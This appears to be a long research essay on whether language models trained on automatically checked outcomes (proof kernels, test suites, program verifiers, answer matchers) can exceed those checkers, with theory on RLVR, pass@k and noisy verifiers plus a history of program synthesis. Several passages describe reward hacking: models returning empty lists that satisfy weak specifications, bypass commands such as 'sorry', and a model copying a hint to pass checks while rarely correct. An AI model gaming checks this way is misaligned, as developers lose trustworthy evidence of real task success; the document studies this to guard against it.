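# Can systems trained on automatically checked outcomes exceed their checkers? Evidence from program synthesis, theorem proving and formal verification

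## What checkers check, and four ways to exceed them

In a few kinds of work, a computer program can tell whether an attempt has succeeded. It can check a mathematical proof written in a language exact enough for a machine to follow, and it can test code by running it and comparing the output with what was expected. AI developers use these verdicts to train language models. A model attempts many problems, a program accepts or rejects each attempt, and the developers adjust the model to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Whether the model can become better than that program is several questions, because "better" can mean more than one thing.

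A *checker* is a program that automatically accepts or rejects an attempt. It compares the attempt with a *specification*, a written statement of what to check, such as a theorem, a set of tests or a contract on a program. The specification only approximates the *intended task*, which is what people wanted. A domain is formal when the attempts and the rules for accepting them are both exactly defined, so that a verdict needs no human judgement once the specification exists. Writing the specification does need judgement, and many of the problems arise at that stage.

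### Four kinds of checker

A proof kernel gives the strongest verdicts. It is the core of a proof assistant, a program in which people write theorems and proofs in a formal language. Most recent AI proofs use the proof assistant Lean, which is also a programming language. The author of a proof, human or model, usually writes a script of commands called tactics. Running the script produces an explicit proof in Lean's basic logic, and the kernel, a small program, checks every step of that proof. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, bugs in the tactics therefore do not compromise the system's soundness, and sceptics can export the proof and check it with a separately written program.

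Acceptance by the kernel guarantees that the theorem, exactly as stated, follows from the definitions and axioms in use, but not that the statement captures what its author meant. Lean's reference manual treats these as separate questions, and it is easy to state something other than what one meant. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 = 0. The claim that n − 1 is always smaller than n, which most readers would think obvious, is therefore false in Lean for the natural number 0. The manual also groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with potentially malicious code. For high-risk cases, it describes a stricter procedure in which a tool rebuilds the proof in isolation and confirms that the theorem proved is the one posed.

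A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Passing guarantees the right output only on those seven or eight inputs, while a function of two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a later version, HumanEval+, which adds roughly 764 tests per problem. The added tests expose many more wrong programs, but passing still guarantees the right output only on the inputs tested.

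Program verifiers cover the inputs that tests leave out. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer gives each routine a contract, which consists of a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the result. According to the Dafny user guide, the tool translates the program and contract into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for formulas about numbers, arrays and the like. Verus does the same for Rust. In Lean, the programmer states correctness as a theorem and the kernel checks the proof. If the verifier accepts a program, the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition, unless the verifier itself has a bug.

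As a tradeoff, verifiers reject many correct programs. They need annotations such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop, and *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) identifies writing these annotations as the bottleneck in practice. Verifiers also accept every program when no input can meet the precondition. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) describes a study of student groups using that verifier, in which three groups wrote contradictory contracts and obtained meaningless acceptances.

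A final-answer matcher is much cruder. It extracts the last number or expression from a written solution and compares it with a stored answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, describes matchers for about 15,000 school and competition mathematics problems. Acceptance guarantees only that the final answer agrees with the answer key, and the reasoning can be nonsense. The comparison is also difficult because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found a 41-point spread in reliability among widely used matchers.

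### A sorting routine with half a specification

Suppose someone wants a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers, and writes this postcondition:

> for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j]

In words, the condition requires the output to be in order. Given the input [3, 1, 3], the routine should return [1, 3, 3], which satisfies the condition, but so do [1, 3] and [7, 8]. The empty list also satisfies it, because the condition applies to pairs of positions and the empty list has none. A program verifier will therefore certify, for every possible input, a one-line routine that ignores its input and returns the empty list. The certification is correct, since the routine meets the specification, but the routine fails the intended task.

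The missing condition is that the output must be a permutation of the input, with the same numbers occurring the same number of times. With both conditions in place, every input has exactly one acceptable output. For [3, 1, 3], only [1, 3, 3] passes, while the empty list, [1, 3] and [7, 8] all fail. But the specification doesn't limit running time, so it still misses part of the intended task if speed matters. A routine that tries every ordering until it finds a sorted one meets both conditions, yet it may have to try 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings for a list of 20 different numbers.

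It is also harder to prove that a program meets the better specification. In *The AutoProof Verifier*, every student group with consistent contracts could prove that its output was in order, a condition that an empty list also satisfies. The groups had the most trouble with the permutation condition.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, asked language models to write programs together with proofs that the programs met given specifications. One specification was supposed to require a sorted list without duplicates. It actually required that the output be sorted and that a number be in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. A model returned the empty list, with a valid proof. No number is in the empty list or occurs there once, so both sides of the "exactly when" are false for every number, and the condition holds. Any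 sorted selection from the input, without repeats, would also have passed. From a manual sample, the researchers estimated that roughly 9% of the specifications behind successful solutions were too weak.

A checker that accepts the empty-list routine returns a *false positive*, meaning that it accepts a wrong attempt. A *false negative* is a correct attempt that the checker rejects. Writing < instead of ≤ in the postcondition would produce false negatives, since the correct output [1, 3, 3] would fail. A verifier can also produce a false negative under a perfect specification if it fails to prove a correct routine because nobody wrote down the loop invariant. Both terms compare the verdict with the intended task, so a bug-free kernel can still return a false positive if it checked the wrong theorem.

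*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses the two errors as rates. If a checker accepts 20 of 100 wrong attempts and rejects 5 of 100 right ones, its false positive rate is 20%, its false negative rate is 5%, and 175 of its 200 verdicts, or 87.5%, are correct.

### Two ways to train on verdicts

Expert iteration is the simpler loop. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, ran it with Lean as the checker:

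1. Collect statements to prove. Nobody needs to supply proofs of them.
2. Let the current model attempt each statement one or more times.
3. Keep the proofs that Lean accepts.
4. Remove duplicate steps, add the rest to the training data, and train on the result.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new model.

Each round started again from the same *base model*, the model before any training on checked outcomes, and trained it on all the proofs found so far. The hope is that after each round the model can prove a few harder statements, and that training on those proofs helps it prove still harder ones. This only works if the collection has statements at many levels of difficulty, because the model learns nothing from a statement when every attempt to prove it fails.

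The other loop is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a name that *Tulu 3* introduced. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a large run of it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the figures below come from the model that the company called R1-Zero:

1. Draw a batch of questions, 32 at a time.
2. Sample several attempts at each, in this case 16.
3. Run the checker on every attempt and turn its verdict into a number, the reward. DeepSeek used answer matching for mathematics and test cases for code, with a further reward for correct formatting.
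4. Adjust the model so that attempts with a higher reward than the rest of their group become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat, for 10,400 steps.

In *Tulu 3* the reward is 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and training maximises the average of

> reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a statistical measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) of how far the model's outputs have drifted, and β sets how heavily drift counts. The penalty discourages the model from abandoning everything else it learned in order to please the checker. Verdicts need not be all-or-nothing, either. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) suggests partial rewards in Dafny and Verus for leaving fewer conditions unproved, and in Lean for closing some of a proof's subgoals.

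Plain expert iteration trains the model to imitate successful attempts, while RLVR also pushes it away from failed ones. The checker does not supply a worked solution in either loop.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

A model that rarely solves a problem in one attempt may still solve it if given many. Pass@k measures this as the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

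One could measure pass@k by making k attempts at each problem and looking for a success, but the results are noisy. Chen and colleagues instead make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the c attempts that pass. They then work out how often a random choice of k from those n would include a success. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. For one problem the estimate is therefore

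> pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. Take n = 10 attempts, of which c = 2 pass, and let k = 5. Then C(8, 5) = 56 and C(10, 5) = 252, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. It is tempting to take the success rate of 2 in 10 and compute 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 0.67. That shortcut is biased and on average comes out too low. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 and values of k up to 100.

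Every fault in the checker also affects pass@k, and a large k makes the effect worse. If the answers to a set of problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and the checker only matches answers, a program that guesses at random has a pass@1000 of about 63%.

### Four senses of exceeding

So whether a system can exceed its checker depends on the comparison. There are at least four ways to compare them, and a system that exceeds its checker in one way may not do so in another.

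A system exceeds its checker in the *search* sense when it finds solutions that the checker can recognise but could not find. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any person to check, but the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker on it and confirmed it the next day, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* recounts. A kernel has no method for producing such a proof. Combined with a program that lists every possible text, it would eventually reach any proof, so "could not find" has to mean with any feasible amount of computing. Showing that a system exceeds its checker in this sense requires an accepted solution, faithful to the intended task, that a search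 using little computing and the same checker does not find. To credit the training, one also has to show that the untrained model would not have found it. Final-answer matchers fit the search sense badly, because somebody had to know the answer before storing it in the key.

A system exceeds its checker in *accuracy* if it is right on the intended task more often than the checker's verdicts are. In the example above, 87.5% of the checker's verdicts were correct, so a model trained on them that solved 92% of its problems correctly would have exceeded the checker. Showing this requires a better judge than the checker, such as careful human graders or a far larger test suite, applied to both the model's solutions and the checker's verdicts. A model has almost no room to exceed a proof kernel in this sense, except where the formal statement is wrong.

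*Reach* means that training on the checker's verdicts lets a model solve problems that its base model could not solve in many attempts. The checker supplied no solutions, so this ability would go beyond what either the checker or the base model could provide at the start. In an early comparison, Polu and colleagues ran expert iteration alongside repeated sampling without retraining. With equal compute, the retrained models proved considerably more. This shows that training beats a given amount of extra sampling, but not that the base model would never have found the additional proofs. Better evidence would be pass@k for both models at very large k, on problems outside the training set, with a checker that lucky guesses do not satisfy. Even then, a thousand failures in a row would show only that the base model's chance of success is probably below 0.3% per attempt.

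A system exceeds its checker in the *transfer* sense when it improves on tasks the checker cannot judge. A model trained on competition mathematics might come to write better legal analysis. Early evidence was mixed at best. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero, trained only on checkable reasoning tasks, remained limited in writing and open-domain question answering. DeepSeek added other kinds of training to produce the finished R1, so any improvement in R1's prose cannot count as transfer from the checker's verdicts. A clean test would have people grade a model's work on unchecked tasks before and after training on verdicts alone.

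### Why reward hacking is none of these

*Reward hacking* means gaining the checker's approval without doing the intended task, and it can look like success in a table of results. If a model learns that the empty list passes, its acceptance rate and pass@k both rise, and if the base model never found the trick, the gain resembles reach. But the model has found no new solution to the intended task. In the accuracy sense it has become worse, because it is now right less often than its acceptance rate suggests.

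*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says that a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker", but also warns about solutions that satisfy the letter of the code but not the spirit. The first claim is roughly right if it means that a model can't fake meeting the specification, but a program can meet the specification without doing the intended task. The claim also holds only if the checker is properly guarded. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen for programs that bypassed the proof checker with commands such as `assume(false)` in Dafny or `sorry` in Lean, which tell the system to accept something without proof.

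The empty list passes that kind of screening because its proof is valid. The file with the faulty specification contained an ordinary test, one input list with its expected output, but only as a comment, which Lean ignores. Running the test would have shown that the program was wrong.

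## Theory: what a verdict of pass or fail can teach

### Finding and checking

Training on verdicts relies on the fact that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Suppose someone wants to colour a map of 50 countries with three colours so that no two neighbours match. They can check a finished map by looking at each border once. Trying every possible colouring could take 3⁵⁰ attempts, or about 7 × 10²³.

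In complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, a problem is in NP if a program can check any proposed solution in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in P if a program can solve it in polynomial time. Searching for a proof below a given length is in NP, because a program can quickly check any fully written-out proof of that length. Nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P.

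Most complexity theorists think that P and NP differ, but intuitions about difficulty have failed before. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, recalls that Andrey Kolmogorov challenged his seminar over the belief that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, and that Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a much faster method. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by one of its models and checked in Lean, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was a standard conjecture about the difficulty of one NP problem. The new algorithm is not polynomial and, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes, leaves P versus NP open.

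Leonid Levin, one of the founders of this theory, also showed in the early 1970s that a fast checker is enough to define a search method that is, in one sense, optimal:

1. Consider every possible program, written in binary.
2. Run them all in parallel, and give a program of length l a share 2⁻ˡ of the computing time.
3. Run the checker on everything that the programs output.
4. Stop at the first output that the checker accepts.

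If some program of length l solves the problem, this method also solves it. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives an upper bound on the total time of 2ˡ times the sum of that program's running time and the time needed to check its answer. The factor 2ˡ doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so asymptotically no other method is faster by more than a constant factor. But for a program of 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of text, that factor is roughly 10³⁰¹.

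Nearly everything of interest here depends on the size of the constant, even though the problem is solvable in principle. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) argues more generally against dismissing such quantities as practical details. Levin doubts that the constant must be huge. Each wasted bit in a program's encoding doubles the search time, so a good search needs a very economical language for expressing ideas. Humans proved Fermat's Last Theorem with brains that evolved for jumping in trees, which suggests to him that brains contain some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. He leaves open whether there is a search algorithm that nobody could speed up tenfold.

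A language model can be seen as a different way of dividing up the computing time. If it writes a correct proof with probability q per attempt, it needs 1/q attempts on average. Training that raises q from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻²⁰ cuts the expected number from about a trillion to about a million. Exceeding a checker in the search sense means shrinking Levin's constant until the search becomes feasible, which the theory neither rules out nor guarantees.

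Research on interactive proofs suggests that a weak checker can sometimes check claims made by a much stronger system without solving the problem itself. Suppose a powerful prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. A weak verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they are the same apart from labels, the shuffled copy contains no trace of its origin, so the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly in twenty rounds in a row is less than one in a million.

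Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a polynomial-time verifier that tosses coins and asks a prover questions can check any claim that a computer with polynomial memory could settle, however long that computer would need. Most theorists believe that this class of claims is much larger than NP. The guarantee holds against every prover, including a dishonest one. A proof kernel offers a similar guarantee for the statement it checks, but a suite of eight fixed tests does not. Shamir's theorem assumes that the prover already has the necessary ability, so it doesn't show how to train one. The usual RLVR checker also differs from Shamir's verifier because it returns one verdict on a finished attempt, without asking questions.

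Jason Wei makes the optimistic case in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions for verifiability: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by quality. As evidence, he says that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that nearly all popular ones meet the first four conditions. But he also says that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

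The fifth condition deserves more weight than the slogan suggests. Recovering a 256-bit encryption key from a message and its encrypted version meets the first four, since a computer can test a guess in microseconds. With a well-designed cipher, however, a guess with 255 correct bits fails in the same way as a guess with none. This is a counterexample to the slogan only if the task is "possible to solve", which can't be determined from how easy it is to check. Wei answers that averaging pass-or-fail verdicts over many examples can give a graded reward, though this requires some of the attempts to pass.

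Proof kernels also have a limit that more search cannot remove. A kernel accepts only proofs in its own logic, and Kurt Gödel's work of 1931 implies that any consistent system with mechanically recognisable axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A model trained on the kernel's verdicts gets no reward for these statements, however strong the informal case for them. The verdicts also don't show that the statements are unprovable, because a failed attempt at an impossible proof gets the same verdict as a failed attempt at a hard one. Hutter accepts a similar limit in his search method, which covers problems that Levin's does not but excludes any program without a correctness proof, even if the program works.

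People can partly get around the ceiling. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory. That fact is itself a theorem, which Jesse Michael Han and Floris van Doorn have proved in Lean. People can also add a new axiom. The kernel will then check what follows from it, but people must still judge whether the axiom is true. The ceiling is probably far above most current training, which mostly uses statements known to have proofs.

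### When every attempt fails

A much closer limit appears when a solution exists but the model almost never finds it. The group comparison that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero is called GRPO. If attempt i receives reward rᵢ, then

> advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The training step makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage.

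Suppose the rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction m of the group passes. The mean reward is then m and the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)). Leaving out ε, each passing attempt has an advantage of √((1 − m)/m) and each failing attempt has an advantage of −√(m/(1 − m)). If 8 of 16 attempts pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one passes, its advantage is +3.87 and that of each of the 15 failures is −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect.

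If none pass, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so all the numerators are zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The same happens when all the attempts pass, but then there is less left to learn. Plain expert iteration also learns nothing from a group in which no attempt passes.

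The chance that all G attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the success rate. For p = 0.001 and G = 16 this is 0.999¹⁶, or about 98.4%.

| Success rate per attempt | All 16 attempts fail | All 256 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | below 0.1% |
| 1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 77.4% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 97.5% |

If R1-Zero had a success rate of 0.1% on each of the 32 questions in a batch, only about one group in every two batches would contain a success. Larger groups are more likely to contain one but require more attempts, and each success still takes about 1,000 attempts on average, whatever the group size.

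Learning is slow even apart from the empty groups. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the average motion for a single problem. They describe the model by one adjustable number z, which determines the probability p of a right answer through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). On average, an update moves z by p(1 − p) times the gap between the advantages of right and wrong attempts. With a perfect checker and a large group, that gap is 1/√(p(1 − p)). A small change in z changes p by another factor of p(1 − p). Multiplying the three gives

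> speed of learning ∝ [p(1 − p)]^1.5

which is greatest at p = 0.5. At p = 0.001 it is about 4,000 times smaller.

If p is exactly zero, training changes nothing. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can sharpen and reweight what a base model already does occasionally, but cannot reliably take it further. Strictly speaking, a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so the barrier is again the amount of sampling needed. In practice, though, a proof with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰ is as unreachable as one with probability zero.

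A more important gap in the argument is that the equation treats each problem separately, while in a real network, training on one problem changes the success rate on others. If practice on easier problems lifts a hard one from 0.1% to 5%, the share of groups of 16 with at least one success rises from 1.6% to 56%. Polu and colleagues relied on this effect when they mixed statements of different difficulty, but we can't tell from the theory how often it works. Cai, Fang and colleagues instead give the model a few worked solutions from a stronger teacher, but then some of the new ability comes from the teacher rather than the checker.

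### Checkers that err at random

In this region, where a perfect checker gives almost no training signal, a flawed one gives a noisy signal. Suppose it accepts every right attempt and also 5% of wrong ones. At a success rate of 0.1%, 57% of groups of 16 contain an accepted attempt, compared with 1.6% under a perfect checker, but 98% of the accepted attempts are wrong. If the errors are random, training on these verdicts still pushes the model in the right direction on average.

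Let p be the model's accuracy on the intended task. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of right attempts that the checker accepts, and FPR is the false positive rate. Right attempts make up a share p of the total and wrong ones 1 − p, so

> expected reward = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p(TPR − FPR)

Expected reward is linear in p. If TPR is greater than FPR, expected reward rises with p and is highest only when the system is right every time.

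The checker in the earlier example accepted 20% of wrong attempts and rejected 5% of right ones, so a model that is right with probability p has an expected reward of 0.20 + 0.75p. That is 0.575 for a model that is right half the time and 0.95 for a perfect one. Trained for long enough, the model would approach 100% accuracy, but the checker's verdicts on its work would be right only 95% of the time, because the checker would still reject one right answer in twenty. The model would then have exceeded its checker in accuracy. This is possible because the model learns from the average of many verdicts, even though each one is unreliable.

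The difference TPR − FPR is known as Youden's index, J. Rad and colleagues show that, with random errors, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong attempts becomes J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Their equation of motion is then

> rate of change of p = η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

with η setting the size of the training steps. Everything on the right apart from J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, accuracy climbs towards 1. At zero it has no tendency to move either way, and below zero it falls towards 0. Rad and colleagues call this a phase transition, and found the predicted boundary when they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems with artificially corrupted verdicts.

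Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is positive, noise slows learning without changing where it ends, which they summarise as "rate, not fate". They estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. Their summary may be too reassuring for anyone with a limited training budget. In their analysis, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the checker never rejects a right answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Late in training, a hundredfold reduction in error therefore takes 100 times as long with false negatives, compared with 10 times as long without them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that at J = 0.3 Rad and colleagues' noisy runs ended with scores of 14.6 and 16.0, against 20.8 with clean verdicts. The run with more false positives had the lower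 score, so J doesn't capture every effect of noise.

### One round of filtering and several rounds of training

One can also use a flawed checker without any training, by sampling until an attempt passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this has a ceiling. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted attempts that are right is

> p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

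For p = 0.1, TPR = 1 and FPR = 0.05, this is 0.1/0.145, or 69%. A larger budget makes it more likely that something passes, but what passes is still wrong 31% of the time. Even with unlimited attempts, this model would be less accurate than one that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues found such cases with real models. They sampled programs for two sets of coding problems, kept those that passed the ordinary tests, and ran much larger test suites on them. Weaker models had more false positives, and some could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o with any number of retries. More retries can even make results worse, because the easy problems are solved within a few attempts and an accepted program for one of the remaining hard problems is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one,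 the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for computing. They exempt proof checkers because a false positive rate of zero removes the ceiling, but this applies to the formal statement, which may not capture the intended task.

Resampling stops at 69% because it leaves the model unchanged, while training can approach 100% because each round starts from a more accurate model. Suppose the model learns to imitate its accepted attempts perfectly, which raises its accuracy to 69%, and then repeats the loop. Each round multiplies the odds of being right by TPR/FPR, which is 20 here, so the odds go from 1:9 to 20:9, then 400:9, then 8,000:9. The corresponding accuracies are 10%, 69%, 97.8% and 99.9%.

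The later rounds help only if the checker's errors are independent from one round to the next. A test suite usually repeats its errors. A wrong program that passes the tests in the first round will pass them again in the second, so the odds stay at 20:9.

### Errors that repeat

The formula for expected reward used a single false positive rate for all wrong attempts, which is reasonable if a checker errs at random. But most real errors are tied to particular answers, like the empty list that satisfied half a specification for sorting. The false positive rate for such an answer is 100%, so the checker rewards it as much as a correct routine.

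Suppose a model's attempts at a problem are right 10% of the time, wrong but always accepted 5% of the time, and wrong and always rejected the other 85%. The right answers and the accepted wrong ones receive the same reward. If training increases both in proportion, the model ends up right two times in three, with every attempt accepted. By the theory of random errors, the same checker should lead the model to near-perfect accuracy, because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 5/90, or 5.6%, which gives a J of 0.94.

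The model could also end up much worse. Rad and colleagues prove that in their version of GRPO, when several kinds of attempt earn the same reward, the kind that is most common at the start takes over. They intended this as a result about right answers, where the model loses its variety of methods, but the same mathematics applies to a repeated error. Suppose the 10% of attempts that are right consist of three different methods, with shares of 4%, 3% and 3%. The accepted wrong answer, at 5%, is then the most common rewarded kind, so it takes over and accuracy falls to zero, even though the checker started with a J of 0.94. J itself falls during training because the checker accepts a growing share of the remaining wrong attempts. Measuring the checker on the base model's attempts would have given no warning of this.

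Gupta and Joshi reach a compatible conclusion in their survey, that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They call a false positive exploitable if the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behaviour. By that standard, an error can repeat and still do little damage. If the answer key is wrong for one question in ten, and the wrong entries have nothing in common, a model can memorise the individual answers but has no general habit to learn from them. A flaw that one trick exploits across thousands of problems is far more dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) places real but weak test suites well inside the region of positive J, and finds that the share of accepted errors did not grow during training on them.

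### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an exact condition for the harmful case. They assume a checker that never changes and never rejects a right answer. Let a be the share of attempts that it accepts, and h the share of those accepted attempts that are wrong. Correctness is then a(1 − h). Training raises a, which adds right answers, but if h rises too, some of the accepted answers turn from right to wrong. Correctness falls whenever

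> a × (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of increase of a)

Suppose training raises the acceptance rate from 60% to 70%, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 45%. The share of all answers that are both accepted and correct then falls from 42% to 38.5%, even though the reward has risen. If only 35% of accepted answers had been wrong after training, that share would have risen to 45.5%.

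Moya and colleagues trace growth in the share of accepted answers that are wrong to two causes. First, accepted errors contribute to the training update in proportion to that share, so the more common they become, the more strongly training favours them. Second, the changes that make right answers more likely than rejected ones may also favour accepted errors over right answers, in which case progress on the task pushes the share of errors up. These changes can instead favour right answers over accepted errors, and this effect can be strong enough to shrink the share of errors. In a small simulation, the outcome depended on the initial share. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at first, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and later fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

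They also produced the effect in a small language model. The task was to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The result shows how far the acceptance rate can exceed the rate of correct answers, though this was a deliberately bad case because the researchers had first shown the model examples of the cheat.

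Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, tell from the training record whether a checker has accepted wrong answers, even if the record includes every prompt, answer and verdict, as well as the model's parameters and gradients. Their proof compares two worlds with the same checker, one where every accepted answer is right and one where some are wrong. Training uses only the verdicts, which are the same in both worlds, so the two records have the same statistical distribution. Any alarm based on the record must therefore go off equally often in both worlds, and in the first it is always false. Even a developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong can't tell from the record which ones. Nor can any adjustment based on the record alone guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers, because the right and wrong answers could be swapped without changing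 the record.

The proofs apply only to a monitor that has no information about the intended task beyond the verdicts. A programmer who reads the record and sees a sorting routine that returns an empty list will know that something is wrong, but only because the programmer understands sorting. The proofs do show that no statistic of the run, such as a rising reward or a stable gradient, can by itself establish that a model is getting better at the real task.

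Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, in which someone determines whether particular accepted answers are correct. Their method lowers the probability of the accepted errors that the audits find, with an adjustment that keeps this from slowing the overall rise in acceptance. Any probability taken from accepted errors then goes to correct answers. The formal guarantee requires the audits to cover every accepted error the model produces, which is a demanding condition. In the digit task, correctness still reached 95.2% when they audited one in four accepted answers, compared with 97.2% when they audited all of them.

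## The record in program synthesis: from specifications to test suites

Program synthesis means automatically constructing a program from a statement of what it should do. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, mostly with systems that searched for programs and didn't learn. That early work shows how much search alone can achieve with a checker, and how badly it can fail when the checker is weak.

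### When the proof is the program

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of deriving a circuit from mathematical requirements. In 1969 Cordell Green used a theorem prover to produce programs. His method has the prover show that every input has a suitable output, then extracts the program from the proof. Richard Waldinger's thesis of the same year matched parts of proofs to parts of programs. Resolution, a standard rule of inference, produces conditional branches, and mathematical induction produces recursion.

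In 1980 Waldinger and Zohar Manna published a general framework for this approach, known as deductive synthesis. Suppose someone wants the larger of two numbers. The specification is:

> for every x and y there is an M such that x ≤ M, y ≤ M, and (M = x or M = y)

The proof has two cases. If x ≤ y, then M = y meets all the conditions, and otherwise M = x does. Putting the cases together gives the program "if x ≤ y then y, else x".

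Each step of the derivation preserves correctness, so the program is guaranteed to meet the specification, but as with the half-specified sorting routine, it is no better than the specification. The method can still produce an algorithm that is not in the specification. When Manna and Waldinger specified a square root, a single use of resolution introduced binary search, which repeatedly halves the range that contains the answer.

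Deductive synthesis needs a complete specification and a set of axioms about the subject, and few programmers have either. Perhaps its most practical success was Amphion, a NASA system whose programs helped plan photography for the Cassini–Huygens mission to Saturn.

### Learning from counterexamples

Programmers often know the general shape of a solution but not the details. Armando Solar-Lezama's system Sketch lets them write a partial program with holes, marked `??`, and state the desired behaviour as tests or as a simple reference program. Solar-Lezama, in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, calls the search method counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

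1. Start with one random input.
2. Find values for the holes that make the program work on all the inputs collected so far.
3. Give the completed program to a checker, which looks for an input on which it fails.
4. If there is one, add it to the collection and go back to step 2. If not, return the program.

His simplest example is the program x × `??`, where the synthesiser must replace `??` with a constant that makes the result equal x + x for every x. If the first random input is 0, any constant works, so the synthesiser might choose 7. The checker then finds an input on which 7 fails, such as 3, because 3 × 7 is 21 and 3 + 3 is 6. The constant must now work for both 0 and 3, which leaves only 2, and the checker finds no input on which 2 fails.

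The input 3 ruled out every constant except 2, while a bare "fail" would have ruled out only the constant 7. Such a counterexample gives much more information than the usual RLVR checker returns. Solar-Lezama's *Program sketching* (2012) describes a sketch of the AES encryption cipher with more than 1,024 unknown constants of 32 bits each. There are about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ ways to fill in 1,024 such constants, and Sketch found a correct one after analysing 600 candidates.

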